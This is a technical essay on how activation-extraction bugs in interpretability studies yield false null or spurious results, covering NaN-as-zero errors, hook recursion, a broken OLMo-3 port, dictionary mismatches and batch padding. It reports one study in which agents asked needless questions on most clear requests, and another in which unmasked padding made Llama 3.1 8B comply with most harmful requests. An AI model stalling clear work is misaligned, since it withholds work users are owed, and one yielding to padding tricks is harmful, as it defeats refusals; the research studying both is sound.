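The published scores for Pythia-6.9B did not come from constant inputs. The probe's AUROC was 0.603 before the first answer token and 0.604 at the last recorded position, while all-zero activations would have given 0.5 at both. Before fitting the probes, Roy and colleagues reduced the activations to the directions that accounted for 95% of their variance. This took between 97 and 184 directions, depending on the model and the data split, whereas identical vectors would have had no variance.

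The corrected run still produced a different kind of null result. During the answer, the AUROC fell by 0.029 in Qwen2.5-7B but changed by only +0.001 in Pythia-6.9B. Roy and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and which only Qwen2.5-7B had received. However, the change in Pythia-6.9B has a t-statistic of 0.02, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the data are also consistent with a fall as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

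The paper also argues that Pythia-6.9B lacks internal structure, on the grounds that the model's output confidence predicted errors better than the probe did. It calls Pythia-6.9B the only model for which this was true, but its own results show output confidence outperforming the probe in six of the seven models. The paper also used a different method to extract activations from Pythia-6.9B than from the smaller Pythia models. If TransformerLens and the custom hooks produced matching vectors on Pythia-1.4B, that would rule out the extraction method as the cause of the apparent lack of structure.

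*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports a result that closely resembles one from constant inputs. Marín gave language models the same query followed by either a correct or an incorrect answer, such as "911" or "999" after a question about calling an ambulance in the United States, and compared the resulting activations. In the first version, from February 2026, all five of his measurements were at chance in Qwen2 1.5B, but the effects appeared in StableLM-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters. Marín called this "evidence of a genuine absence" and suggested that the ability emerges above a certain size. In the July revision, he calls the flat Qwen2 profile a likely artefact of the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

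One of the measurements shows how a tokenizer could cause this. It compares the network's scores for the two answers, a for the correct token and b for the incorrect one:

κ = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits and the analysis keeps only the first digit, "911" and "999" both become "9", so a equals b and κ is 0.5 whatever the activations contain. Marín reported exactly 0.50 for both answers in Qwen2. The two answers cannot have been reduced to the same token on every query, because the share of attention on the relevant words averaged 0.48 for correct answers and 0.34 for incorrect ones, and identical inputs would have given identical shares. Another warning sign was that the Qwen2 probe in the first version had a valid result at only one layer. It is still unknown whether Qwen2 shows the effects.

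### Hooks that call each other

In the July revision, Marín also used activation patching to look for a layer that makes the model favour the correct answer. He replaced the residual stream entering one layer during the run with the incorrect answer, using the stream from the run with the correct one. The outcome was the logit of the correct token, which is the score the network gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. He measured how much of the difference in logits the patch recovered:

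e = (patched − incorrect) / (correct − incorrect)

A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the correct token's logit.

Earlier versions of this test could fail without warning. According to Marín, versions 4.40 and later of Hugging Face's Transformers library install hooks on every layer when the user sets `output_hidden_states=True`, which makes the model return its hidden activations. His patching code put pre-hooks on the same layers, and the two sets of hooks called each other. Sometimes this continued until Python hit its recursion limit and raised an error. Other times the run finished and returned NaN, which he considers more dangerous.

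Two hooks on one module usually run one after the other. Recursion occurs only if a hook starts another computation that triggers it again. For example, a patching hook might run the whole model on the correct answer to obtain its replacement vector. That inner run reaches the same layer and fires the same hook, which starts another run. Marín does not specify which call caused the recursion in his code, and his description of the library's internals has no independent confirmation.

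The note doesn't explain the NaN values either. They may have come from overflow. The first version of the study ran its models in float16, a number format whose largest finite value is 65,504. If repeated hook calls pushed an activation past that limit, it would become infinite, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN.

NaN can turn into a null result because any greater-than comparison with NaN is false. If a script counts the layers where e is above 0.5, it leaves out any layer where e is NaN. A model in which every patch failed would therefore appear to have no important layers. Averages are safer because an ordinary mean that includes a NaN is also NaN, but researchers often use functions that skip missing values, which hides the failure.

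Marín's fix has several parts. He turns off `output_hidden_states` in the main call and requests hidden activations only for the passes that need them. He also patches one layer at a time and removes the hook in a `finally` block, which Python runs even if the forward pass ends in an error:

```python
handle = layer.register_forward_pre_hook(patch)
try:
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=False)
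finally:
    handle.remove()
```

This prevents the recursion and stops old hooks from affecting later runs. Detecting a NaN with another cause requires a separate check that every output is finite.

The patching results also contained a fault that produced an effect instead of hiding one. These are the average values of e:

| Model | Middle layers | Late layers | Control queries, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
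| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.38 |

In StableLM-2, patching almost any layer seemed to restore the correct answer completely, and on control queries the measured restoration exceeded 100%. Marín concluded that the patch was invalid and traces the fault to how his code matched saved activations to layers. He had checked the matching for models that keep their layers in `model.layers`, but by his account StableLM-2 uses `transformer.h`, where the same index pointed to a different place, so the code inserted nearly final activations at every layer. He kept the StableLM-2 row in his results, labelled it an artefact and excluded it from his conclusion. His corrected code saves and replaces activations with the same kind of hook, so the positions should match in any architecture, but he has left rerunning StableLM-2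 for later work.

He argues that the values are impossible because a patch at the first layer cannot supply the later computation that produces the answer. This is only partly convincing, because the later layers still run after the patch. If the two inputs differ only in their last token, and the patch replaces the whole vector there, everything after it will match the correct run and e will be exactly 1 at every layer. In that design, the StableLM-2 averages near 1 would be less suspicious than the LLaMA-2 averages near 0. This reasoning does not apply if the answers differ at several positions and the patch covers only one of them, and some of the example answers in the revision are full sentences. An average of 1.38 is wrong in either case.

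This gives a simple test of the patching code. If the two inputs have the same length and the patch replaces the vectors at every position entering the first layer, e must equal 1. Any other value means the hook is not working as intended.

Marín found no single layer responsible for the correct answer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B, and he limits this null result to those two models. In Mistral, the effect averaged 0.32 on queries that required a specific fact and −0.06 on neutral ones, but it varied too much between queries for him to treat it as evidence of a particular site. He also does not conclude that the computation is spread over many layers, because his method could have missed a localised cause. To separate these possibilities, he proposes patching several consecutive layers together or changing only selected directions in the residual stream.

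### An undefined correlation recorded as zero

*Phase Space Attention* contains the clearest reversed null of the three studies, because its researchers ran the faulty and corrected analyses on the same trained weights. The networks use a modified form of attention in which each query and key also includes a multiple, γ, of its change since the previous token. In theory, this amplifies rapid variation in the attention scores from one token position to the next. At frequency ω, the predicted increase in power is

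H² = 1 + 4γ(1 + γ) sin²(ω/2)

The researchers calculated how strongly the scores varied at each frequency and correlated the result with this curve. If the theory was right, the correlation would be close to 1.

The error came from the attention mask. The network sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity so that the softmax function, which converts scores into weights, gives those tokens a weight of zero. The analysis took the scores from before the softmax and subtracted their constant part to leave only the variation. Both the scores and the constant part were minus infinity at the masked positions, so the subtraction gave NaN there.

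A single masked position ruins the whole calculation. Suppose the scores for four tokens are 2, 4, −∞ and −∞, and the constant part is 3 for the visible tokens and −∞ for the masked ones. Subtraction gives −1, 1, NaN and NaN. The Fourier transform measures the variation at each frequency by combining all four positions, so every value it returns is NaN. The correlation is then NaN too, and the code recorded it as 0.

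*Phase Space Attention* fixed this in the seventh version of its validation suite by replacing the masked entries with zeros before the transform. The eighth version compared the old and new analyses at seven values of γ. The old analysis gave 0 every time, while the new one gave at least 0.998 for the six positive values of γ.

The correlation at γ = 0 was still 0.0000 after the fix, probably because another undefined value was recorded as zero. When γ is 0, the formula gives H² = 1 at every frequency. Correlation divides by the spread of each set of values, and these values have no spread, so the correlation is undefined. The zero does no harm here because the researchers use it only as a baseline, but "undefined" would be more accurate.

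The attention weights after the softmax contained a clue to the original fault. Masked tokens have an ordinary weight of zero at that stage, so the same analysis worked and gave correlations between 0.92 and 0.96 in the seventh version. A correlation of exactly zero just before the softmax is hard to believe when the correlations just after it are that strong.

Readers can easily overrate the corrected figure because correlation compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their scale. At the highest frequency, theory predicts a gain of 4.84 for γ = 0.6, but the researchers measured 75.97, almost 16 times as much. For γ = 3, the measured gain is nearly five times the prediction. The null result was false, but the data support the predicted shape of the spectrum much better than its predicted size.

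The fault arose after capture, so checking that a hook ran on the right module would not have found it, and the researchers did not need to record the attention scores again.

They found a second false zero in the same suite. One check asked whether queries change substantially from token to token, measured as the size of the change divided by the size of the query. The theory required a ratio above 1 at γ = 2.0, the best-performing setting, but the suite had measured the ratio only at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The code looked up the missing entry with a default:

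```python
SS_results.get(best_g1, {}).get('mean', 0.0)
```

The lookup returned 0.0 and the check failed. When the researchers added 2.0 to the list, they measured a ratio of 1.7107. Comparing the zero with the neighbouring values, 1.7043 at 1.8 and 1.7176 at 2.4, would have shown that it was implausible. Looking up the entry without a default, as `SS_results[best_g1]['mean']`, would have stopped the program with an error.

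## A faulty model port and a mismatched dictionary

A network that is missing a component can still turn every input into a vector of ordinary-looking numbers, so the fault is harder to notice than one that produces all zeros. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) describe such a fault, one of five bugs they found in their own experimental code.

They studied language-model agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user writes "ship the draft addressed to Sam", the workspace contains exactly one such draft, and the agent asks which draft the user means. Four of their five models asked such questions on 84% to 90% of clear requests.

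The researchers wrote prompts in pairs to find what inside the network determines whether it asks or acts. Both prompts in a pair contain an identically worded instruction and a list of three workspace items. The items make the request clear in one prompt and ambiguous in the other. The software compares the two prompts and does not run if anything except the item lines differs.

Zavattari and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token, which is the same formatting token for every prompt. At each layer they trained one logistic probe to predict whether the model would ask a question and another to predict whether the request was ambiguous. They also used activation patching to change only the activation's coordinate along the first probe's direction, setting it to a value based on runs in which the model acted. They then counted how many needless questions turned into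 actions.

### Attention missing from a port

A port is a second implementation of a model, written for a different library. The developer rewrites the model's computation and copies in the trained weights. Interpretability libraries have often used ports so that hooks have the same names in every model. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), who maintains TransformerLens, calls any divergence from the original implementation "a latent source of bugs".

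Zavattari and colleagues first loaded OLMo-3-7B through a port that left an attention weight unfilled. They don't name the library or the weight, but they mention a "legacy port" and a "bridge", which suggest TransformerLens because it has both.

TransformerLens' own OLMo 3 port shows how such a gap could arise. The version in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo3.py* (2026) copies each attention matrix by name in a loop over the layers, so forgetting one line would leave that matrix out of every layer. The program might not stop when a matrix is missing. According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, the library creates weight matrices without setting their values and loads the trained weights in a mode that tolerates missing names. The library's tests execute all 42 statements in the OLMo 3 port, but this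 measure counts only statements that exist, so it cannot reveal a forgotten one.

The effect of the gap follows from how a layer updates the last position, T. Leaving out normalisation and using a single attention head, the layer computes

u = x_T + Σⱼ αⱼ · xⱼ W_V W_O,  j = 1, …, T

x′_T = u + m(u)

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, αⱼ the attention weight on that position, W_V and W_O the value and output matrices, and m the MLP block. The sum is the only term that contains other positions. If W_V or W_O holds only zeros, the sum is zero for every prompt and the layer computes x′_T = x_T + m(x_T).

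Every prompt in the study ends with the same formatting token, so x_T starts as the same embedding each time. The first layer's attention adds nothing, so its MLP block receives the same vector and returns the same result for every prompt. This repeats at every later layer, so the activations at the last position depend only on the formatting token and are bit-for-bit identical across prompts.

Even prompts of different lengths would give matching activations, because OLMo-3 uses rotary position embeddings, which change the queries and keys inside the attention block and add nothing to the residual stream. In a model like GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each embedding, prompts of different lengths would still give different activations, so the fault would be easier to miss.

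The identical activations also suggest which weight was missing. If the query or key matrix held only zeros, every position would get the same attention score, and the network would average the values of all positions. That average would still depend on the prompt, so the activations would have differed. The missing weight was therefore more likely the value or output matrix. It probably held zeros rather than numbers left over in unfilled memory, because a value matrix of leftover numbers would have passed on a scrambled version of the context.

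### The result without the check

Both probes would have had an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer, as with all-zero activations. A reader would have concluded that OLMo-3 represents neither a request's ambiguity nor its own upcoming decision.

Patching would have seemed to confirm this. The study's milder patch moves the activation to the average position of runs in which the model acted, and its stronger patch moves it further by the distance between the averages for asking and acting. If all activations are the same, these averages are equal, so neither patch changes the activation. The probe's direction would also be meaningless, because the usual penalty on large weights would set all its weights to zero.

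The results were very different after Zavattari and colleagues replaced the port. The probe for the coming decision reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 at its best layers. The stronger patch at layer 21 turned 72% of 79 needless questions into actions, while random directions turned none.

Several of the study's other checks would not have exposed the fault:

- The software that generates replies is separate from the software that measures activations, so the agent could have gone on answering sensibly.
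- A check that both programs split the prompt into the same tokens would have passed, because the tokens were correct.
- Probes trained on shuffled labels must score at chance, and they would have.
- Patches along random directions should have little effect, and they would have had none.

Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier could have raised suspicion. The researchers trained such a classifier on simple features of the prompt, such as which words it contains, and it predicted Qwen2.5-3B's decision with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. If it predicted OLMo-3's decision nearly as well as Qwen's, a probe AUROC of exactly 0.5 on OLMo-3 would be hard to believe.

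The fault did not lead to a false null about OLMo-3, but the researchers initially excluded the model from the study. They restored it after loading it with a wrapper around the original Hugging Face code instead of a reimplementation. They had written down a rule for predicting which of two fine-tuning methods would work on a new model. OLMo-3 was the first new model they tried it on, and the result was the opposite of the prediction.

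### Two canaries with opposite expectations

The check that caught the faulty port is a context-sensitivity canary. It runs the network on different prompts and requires the activations at the last position to differ. A minimal version could look like this:

```python
a = last_position(prompt_1)   # same final token,
b = last_position(prompt_2)   # different context
assert torch.isfinite(a).all() and torch.isfinite(b).all()
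assert not torch.equal(a, b)
```

The third line is necessary because NaN does not equal NaN, so two arrays full of NaN would count as different. The prompts also have to end with the same token. If one ended in "Sam" and the other in "Ana", their embeddings would differ and the canary would pass even without attention. The comparison has to come after at least one attention block, because a shared last token has the same embedding in every prompt.

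Zavattari and colleagues also use the opposite kind of canary, in which a probe should find no signal. The activations of two paired prompts must be identical at the last token of the instruction, so if a probe for ambiguity scores above chance there, there is a bug.

Both expectations follow from causal attention, the masking that stops any position from using information from later ones. Suppose two prompts share their first 60 tokens, up to the end of the instruction, and the item list fills tokens 61 to 90. The activation at position 60 depends only on shared tokens, so it must be the same in both prompts. The activation at position 90 also depends on the items, so it should differ in a working network. The canary at position 60 works only if the item list comes after the instruction, because otherwise the activation at the instruction's last token could legitimately carry information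 about the items.

The two canaries detect different faults. The table shows what each would do, given the causal rule, if both used paired prompts.

| Fault | Last prompt token must differ | Last instruction token must match |
|---|---|---|
| Attention adds nothing in any layer | Alarm | No alarm |
| Code always reads the last instruction token | Alarm | No alarm |
| Code reads past the instruction into the item list | No alarm | Alarm |
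| Causal mask is missing | No alarm | Alarm |
| Key matrix contains only zeros | No alarm | No alarm |

The last row shows that a port can pass the context-sensitivity canary with any trace of context, even if attention no longer selects anything. A researcher could catch that fault by comparing the port's outputs with those of the original model, or by planting a known signal and looking for it.

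An experiment in *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) shows how much accuracy a model can lose while its activations still depend on the prompt. Models received a passage followed by a question and answer options, with attention from the options to the passage blocked. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 77.65% to 51.95% on RACE-M, a reading comprehension test, but only from 96.3% to 89.9% on the science questions of SciQ. Tokens after the options could still attend to the passage directly, so a context-sensitivity canary at the last position would have passed.

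The matching canary can also raise false alarms. On a GPU, prompts of different lengths can lead the software to add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so two activations that should be identical may differ in their last digits. If the researcher rescales every coordinate to the same spread before training a probe, these tiny differences become as large as real ones and can trigger the canary. Padding paired prompts to the same length would reduce this risk.

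The same causal rule also allows a check without a probe. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a release of interpretability tools for the same model, reports a test with gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another does. The test showed no influence of later positions on earlier ones.

### Different activations in equivalent networks

Another of the five bugs affected activations that Zavattari and colleagues passed to Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on activations from its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder encodes an activation h as a list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

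f = σ(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The function σ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The matrices and constants are learned in training, so the autoencoder is suited to activations like the ones it was trained on. Gemma Scope was trained on raw activations, but the researchers' measurement software had changed the model's weights after loading them, which altered the values in the residual stream.

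Libraries make such changes to simplify analysis, and they choose changes that leave the network's predictions the same. Centring is a good example. In many transformers, every block reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, which first subtracts the vector's mean and then divides by its spread:

LN(x) = w · (x − mean(x)) / spread(x) + b

Here w and b are learned, and the spread is the square root of the mean squared value after subtracting the mean. The vectors [5, 1, 3] and [2, −2, 0] differ by 3 in every coordinate, so LayerNorm returns the same result for both. A library can therefore remove the mean from everything the layers write to the stream without changing what any later block computes.

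Centring an activation vector can change which features a fixed dictionary detects. Suppose one feature is active when the first coordinate exceeds 4. It is active for [5, 1, 3] but inactive for the centred vector, [2, −2, 0]. A researcher who gave the centred vector to a dictionary trained on raw ones could report that the feature is absent, although the original network has it.

A probe trained on the same kind of activations it will be tested on is much less vulnerable, because it would learn a threshold of 1 instead of 4. The danger is in using something made elsewhere, such as a published dictionary, a steering vector or a probe that another team trained.

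Other changes do not affect the residual stream. TransformerLens can fold LayerNorm's w and b into the weights of the next block, which changes what a hook inside that block records. It can also shift all the output logits by the same amount, which does not change the probabilities.

Comparing the network's predictions with the original's would very probably reveal a missing attention weight, but not these changes, because they preserve the predictions. Larson describes an automatic test suite that checks the outputs of wrapped models against Hugging Face, but matching outputs do not prove that a dictionary will fit the activations.

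Upgrading TransformerLens can change the values that the same hook name returns. In older versions, the standard loading function processed the weights by default, whereas version 3.0 keeps them raw unless the user asks for processing. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, switching on the old behaviour overwrites the weights, and the user has to reload the model to get the raw ones back. Activations extracted before and after the switch in the same notebook may therefore not match. The same documentation does recommend processed weights for direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component contributes to the output logits.

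Zavattari and colleagues say only that preprocessing changed Gemma's residual stream, so it is unclear which preprocessing step was responsible. Gemma's layers use RMSNorm, which divides by the vector's size without subtracting the mean, so centring would alter the model's predictions. The older TransformerLens loader skips centring for such models.

### A reconstruction error that hardly changed

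Before using the dictionary, the researchers tested how sparse its features were and how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. The sparsity looked healthy, but the reconstruction error was 8.65, so they audited the code. They found the preprocessing and added a setting that loads the raw weights. When they measured the error again, it was 8.58.

The measure divides the squared reconstruction error by the variance of the activations across prompts, so predicting the average activation every time would give an error of 1. A score as high as 8.58 can occur even when the error is small relative to the activations, because paired prompts are almost identical, which makes the variance unusually small. Suppose one coordinate is 10.0 in one prompt and 10.2 in the other, and the autoencoder returns 9.5 and 10.7. The squared error is 0.25 and the variance is 0.01, so the measure gives 25, although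 the squared error is only about 0.25% of the squared values.

Zavattari and colleagues therefore switched to measuring error relative to the size of the activations, and this error was 0.18. They recorded the change before looking at any later results. If both measures use squared quantities, the variance across prompts was about 2% of the activations' average squared length.

The small variance inflates both numbers, so it doesn't explain why they are so close. If the variance was about the same in both runs, the fix reduced the squared error by less than 1%. The preprocessing may therefore have changed the activations only slightly, which would fit with a library that skips centring for Gemma. Alternatively, the preprocessing may have changed the variance along with the error. The researchers never ran their later analysis with the mismatched activations, so the effect of the mismatch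 on their conclusions is unknown.

The high error drew attention to a real bug, but most of the error had an unrelated cause. Zavattari and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the discovery to reading rather than to the test. A team with more varied prompts might have seen an acceptable error and not looked for a bug.

After the fix, ten dictionary features predicted the model's decision about as well as the probe on the full activation, which is good evidence that the dictionary could now capture the signal. For ambiguity, fifty features reached an AUROC of only 0.80, against 0.99 for the probe. The researchers conclude that ambiguity is not sparse in this dictionary. A remaining mismatch could also contribute, because Gemma Scope was trained on the base model and the researchers applied it to the instruction-tuned version. The dictionary also seems to fit the last formatting token poorly.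 In a rough trial with five prompts, its error was 0.87 there, compared with 0.34 on ordinary words.

### Which bugs would have changed a conclusion

Only two of the five bugs were extraction errors. Zavattari and colleagues say that a different pair would have "manufactured a conclusion".

| Bug | Extraction error | How they found it | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled attention weight in the OLMo-3 port | Yes | Context-sensitivity canary | False conclusion |
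| Replies continued past the end of the turn | No | Comparison with the model's earlier behaviour | False conclusion |
| Preprocessed activations passed to Gemma Scope | Yes | Reading the code during an audit | Effect never measured |
| Model stayed on the CPU | No | Error message when loading | No conclusion at stake |
| Old model stayed in GPU memory | No | Out-of-memory error | No conclusion at stake |

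The bug in the replies was that the software did not stop OLMo-3 at the end of its turn, and it involved no hidden activations. The next speaker's label stuck to the answer, so "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user". This made the unedited model look worse than it was and every attempt to improve it look better. The researchers disclose that this favoured their own method. They found the bug by checking whether the unedited model behaved the same way in the evaluation as it had during data collection. After they fixed it, the rates of needless questions agreed to within 8 percentage points in all 13 comparisons.

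According to the paper's introduction, "blocking invariants", checks that stop a run when they fail, caught all five bugs. The more detailed account in the appendix does not support this. The comparison that exposed the faulty replies did not stop runs automatically, and the researchers found the dictionary mismatch by reading. Ordinary error messages revealed the two memory and device problems. Only the faulty port was caught by a canary, and the researchers made that canary blocking in every probe run as part of the fix.

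## Reading the wrong token, layer or attention head

Even when a model is complete and correctly loaded, the recording code can read an activation from the wrong token, layer or attention head. The resulting vector still depends on the prompt, so it would usually pass the context-sensitivity canary that detected the faulty port.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) describe three checks against errors of this kind, each of which they added after a failure. They studied how to choose which of a language model's answers a person should review first. The model solved a maths problem and then, in a second prompt, judged whether its solution was correct. One ranking of the answers used p(YES), the probability the model gave to "YES" as its verdict. The other used a probe on the model's attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside each attention block, recorded at the last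 token of the judging prompt. When only 5% of answers could be reviewed, the probe found 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than p(YES) did, across three models and two sets of problems.

### Rebuilding the prompt

Gulati and Wunder generated the verdicts first and later replayed each judging prompt in a separate run to record the attention heads' activations. The replay code rebuilds each prompt from its parts, including formatting tokens that mark who is speaking and an assistant prefill, which is the opening of the model's reply, written in advance by the researcher.

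A change in any part of the prompt can move the last token. Suppose the original prompt had 400 tokens and ended with the three-token prefill "My verdict:", after which the model produced "YES" or "NO". If the replay leaves out the prefill, the prompt has 397 tokens, and index −1, which selects the last position, points to a formatting token. The network may not compute its verdict until the colon, in which case a probe at the earlier position would miss it.

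The opposite mistake can create a false signal. If the rebuilt prompt includes the verdict, index −1 selects "YES" or "NO" itself, which leaks the answer to the probe.

The extraction code now stops unless the checkpoint, tokenizer, prompt and prefill match those used to produce the recorded verdict. Comparing only the text would be a weaker check because two tokenizers can split the same text differently.

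### Matching vectors to records

The second check verifies that each vector is paired with the record it came from. Every stored row now includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from that record's content. If someone later pairs the row with a different record, the fingerprints will not match.

Row numbers alone are not reliable for this. Gulati and Wunder excluded 1,682 of 63,876 generated solutions, nearly all because the length limit had cut them off. Suppose an activation file covers five solutions but the label file omits the second:

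| Row | Activation from | Label from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solution 1 | Solution 1 |
| 2 | Solution 2 | Solution 3 |
| 3 | Solution 3 | Solution 4 |
| 4 | Solution 4 | Solution 5 |
| 5 | Solution 5 | None |

The files have different lengths, but Python's `zip` function, a common way to pair two lists, stops at the end of the shorter one without an error or warning. Every row after the first would then have the wrong label.

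If neighbouring problems are unrelated, the wrong labels are effectively random. When a share q of the rows keep their correct labels, a probe whose true AUROC is A will score

0.5 + q(A − 0.5)

An AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.71 if half the rows are mismatched and to 0.5 if all are. Training the probe on mismatched rows would lower the score further. If the file is sorted by difficulty, neighbouring solutions are likely to have the same label, and the score would fall less.

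Running the model again can also cause a mismatch. Gulati and Wunder found that only about 47% of outputs were byte-for-byte identical across runs with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and should in principle give the same text every time. A researcher who took activations from one run and labels from another could therefore pair some vectors with a different answer's label, even if every row number was right.

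A fingerprint has to cover the data itself. In the same study, an outdated file of verdict probabilities passed every check based on settings and software versions because those checks did not cover its contents. The researchers found the outdated file by recomputing p(YES) for every record and comparing it with the value saved when the model gave its verdict. In the final data, the two values agree exactly.

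*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports a similar problem in a study of sparse autoencoders. Noël corrected the code that sampled features and saved new results, but the analysis still loaded some of the old files. One comparison, meant to show the effect of using more text, instead compared two samples that shared only 7 of 240 features. The code no longer compares files that share fewer than 80% of their features.

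### Splitting a layer's output into heads

An attention block joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector before projecting them back to the residual stream. To study the heads separately, the recording code has to cut this vector into pieces of the right width. Take a layer with two heads, each four numbers wide:

```python
x = torch.tensor([1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8])

x.reshape(-1, 4)   # [1, 2, 3, 4] and [5, 6, 7, 8]
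x.reshape(-1, 2)   # [1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6] and [7, 8]
```

With `-1`, PyTorch works out the number of rows. The second call returns four "heads", each half of a real one, without an error because 8 is divisible by 2. A width of 3 would fail. `x.reshape(2, 2)`, with the true number of heads, would also fail, because that shape holds only four numbers.

Gulati and Wunder say that a wrong head dimension once split their real heads in half this way. They don't say which model was affected, but Gemma 3 12B is a plausible candidate. Its heads are 256 numbers wide, while those of the study's other two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are 128 wide. Using a width of 128 would split Gemma's 16 heads into 32 halves.

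Reshaping doesn't change the activation values, so it wouldn't affect a probe trained on the whole layer. It can cause errors when a study scores each head separately, as this one did to select the 32 heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a head separates the two groups by two standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If each half of the head carries an equal share of the signal with independent noise, each half separates the groups by 1.41 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

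A signal can also depend on both halves. Suppose a number in the first half contains a signal that differs by 1 between the groups, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and a number in the second half contains only that same noise. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers the signal perfectly. On its own, the first half has an AUROC of about 0.53 and the second exactly 0.5, so neither is likely to make the top 32, and the study would then miss a head that carries a perfect signal.

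Head numbers would also be wrong. In the small example, the third "head" is the first half of the model's second head, so a researcher who tried to switch off head 3 would either find that the model has no such head or switch off only half of head 2.

Each saved file now records the model's name and head layout, and the probe code rejects a head width that doesn't match. The loading code also rejects files that predate the three checks, because they cannot be verified. Two earlier model checkpoints are therefore missing from the main results, and Gulati and Wunder stress that the checkpoints' scores were not the reason. The old files may have been correct. The study gives no figures for how any of the three failures changed a result, so it provides no evidence that any of them produced a false null.

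The researchers also report that two separate analysis programs gave nearly the same results, which is good evidence against mistakes in the analysis. But if both programs loaded the same stored activations, an extraction error that halved the heads would have affected both sets of results. The public release includes the extraction code but not the activation files, so outsiders would have to extract the activations again to check them.

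### Padding in a batch

To run several texts through a model at once, software usually puts them in a rectangular array and fills the gaps with padding tokens. Here is a batch with texts of five and eight tokens, with the short text padded on either side:

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | s | t | u | v | w | x | y | z |
| Short text, right padding | a | b | c | d | e | PAD | PAD | PAD |
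| Short text, left padding | PAD | PAD | PAD | a | b | c | d | e |

With right padding, index −1 selects z in the long text but a padding token in the short one. The last real token is at the last position that contains a one in the attention mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks the real tokens. This method works with padding on either side. It is safer than counting the short text's real tokens and reading index 5 − 1 = 4, which selects e with right padding but b with left padding.

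Reading padding tokens can hide a signal. Suppose the last real token separates positive and negative cases by two standard deviations, and a padding token carries no signal. Suppose also that the probe's scores for padding tokens are centred midway between the two groups, with the same spread. In batches of two texts with different lengths, half of all readings come from padding. If length is unrelated to the label, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to

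(0.92 + 0.76 + 0.76 + 0.50) / 4 ≈ 0.74

The four terms cover pairs with two real tokens, pairs with one real token and one padding token (in either order), and pairs with two padding tokens. When all 16 texts in a batch have different lengths, 15 of the 16 readings come from padding and the AUROC is about 0.53. A trial run with one text at a time would give the full 0.92, because a single text needs no padding.

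These figures are somewhat pessimistic. A padding token on the right can still attend to the real tokens before it, so its vector may carry some of the signal.

The same mistake can create a false signal if length is related to the label. Suppose a network holds no information about whether a run will fail, but 80% of failed runs and only 20% of successful ones are the longer text in a batch of two. A probe can then score well just by telling real tokens from padding. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run has the real token and the successful one has padding 64% of the time. In another 32% of pairs, both have real tokens or both have padding. These ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Repeating the extraction with one text per batch would reveal the problem, but shuffling the labels would not, because the score would fall to 0.5, as it should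 for a working probe.

### Padding that changes the computation

In the cases above, the network computed everything correctly, but the code read the wrong position. If the researcher saved the activations at every position, they can correct the error by choosing the right index. A missing or incorrect attention mask, by contrast, can make the network treat padding as part of the text.

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of unmasked padding on ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They placed up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and deliberately set the mask to mark them as real. They then computed the cosine similarity between each layer's activations with and without padding (1 means the two vectors point the same way) and averaged it over the layers and 128 prompts.

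Similarity fell most in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen 1.8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and much less in the Gemma models. The models' output often changed too. Its quality dropped sharply in both Llama 2 models and Qwen 1.8B with four or more padding tokens. Llama 2 7B answered the question "Are you a human?" normally after four padding tokens, gave an empty reply after eight and produced fragments of words and numbers after sixteen. With fewer than 32 padding tokens, Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused harmful requests, but with 128 it complied with 77.5% of them.

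Activations can change a lot and still contain the information a probe is meant to detect. Himelstein and colleagues also measured how clearly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups. The separation weakened slightly in most models but had no clear relation to the amount of padding. A probe trained and tested with the same number of padding tokens might therefore still work. In an ordinary batch, though, shorter texts receive more padding, so the resulting changes in activations would follow text length and could create another false signal.

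The experiment shows what happens when someone makes this mistake, and it was not designed to measure how often people do. The effect also depends on the side. Because of causal attention, padding on the right leaves the real tokens unchanged even without a mask:

| Padding | Mask | Index −1 in the short text | Activations of real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Padding token | Correct |
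| Right | Missing | Padding token | Correct |
| Left | Correct | Last real token | Correct |
| Left | Missing | Last real token | Changed |

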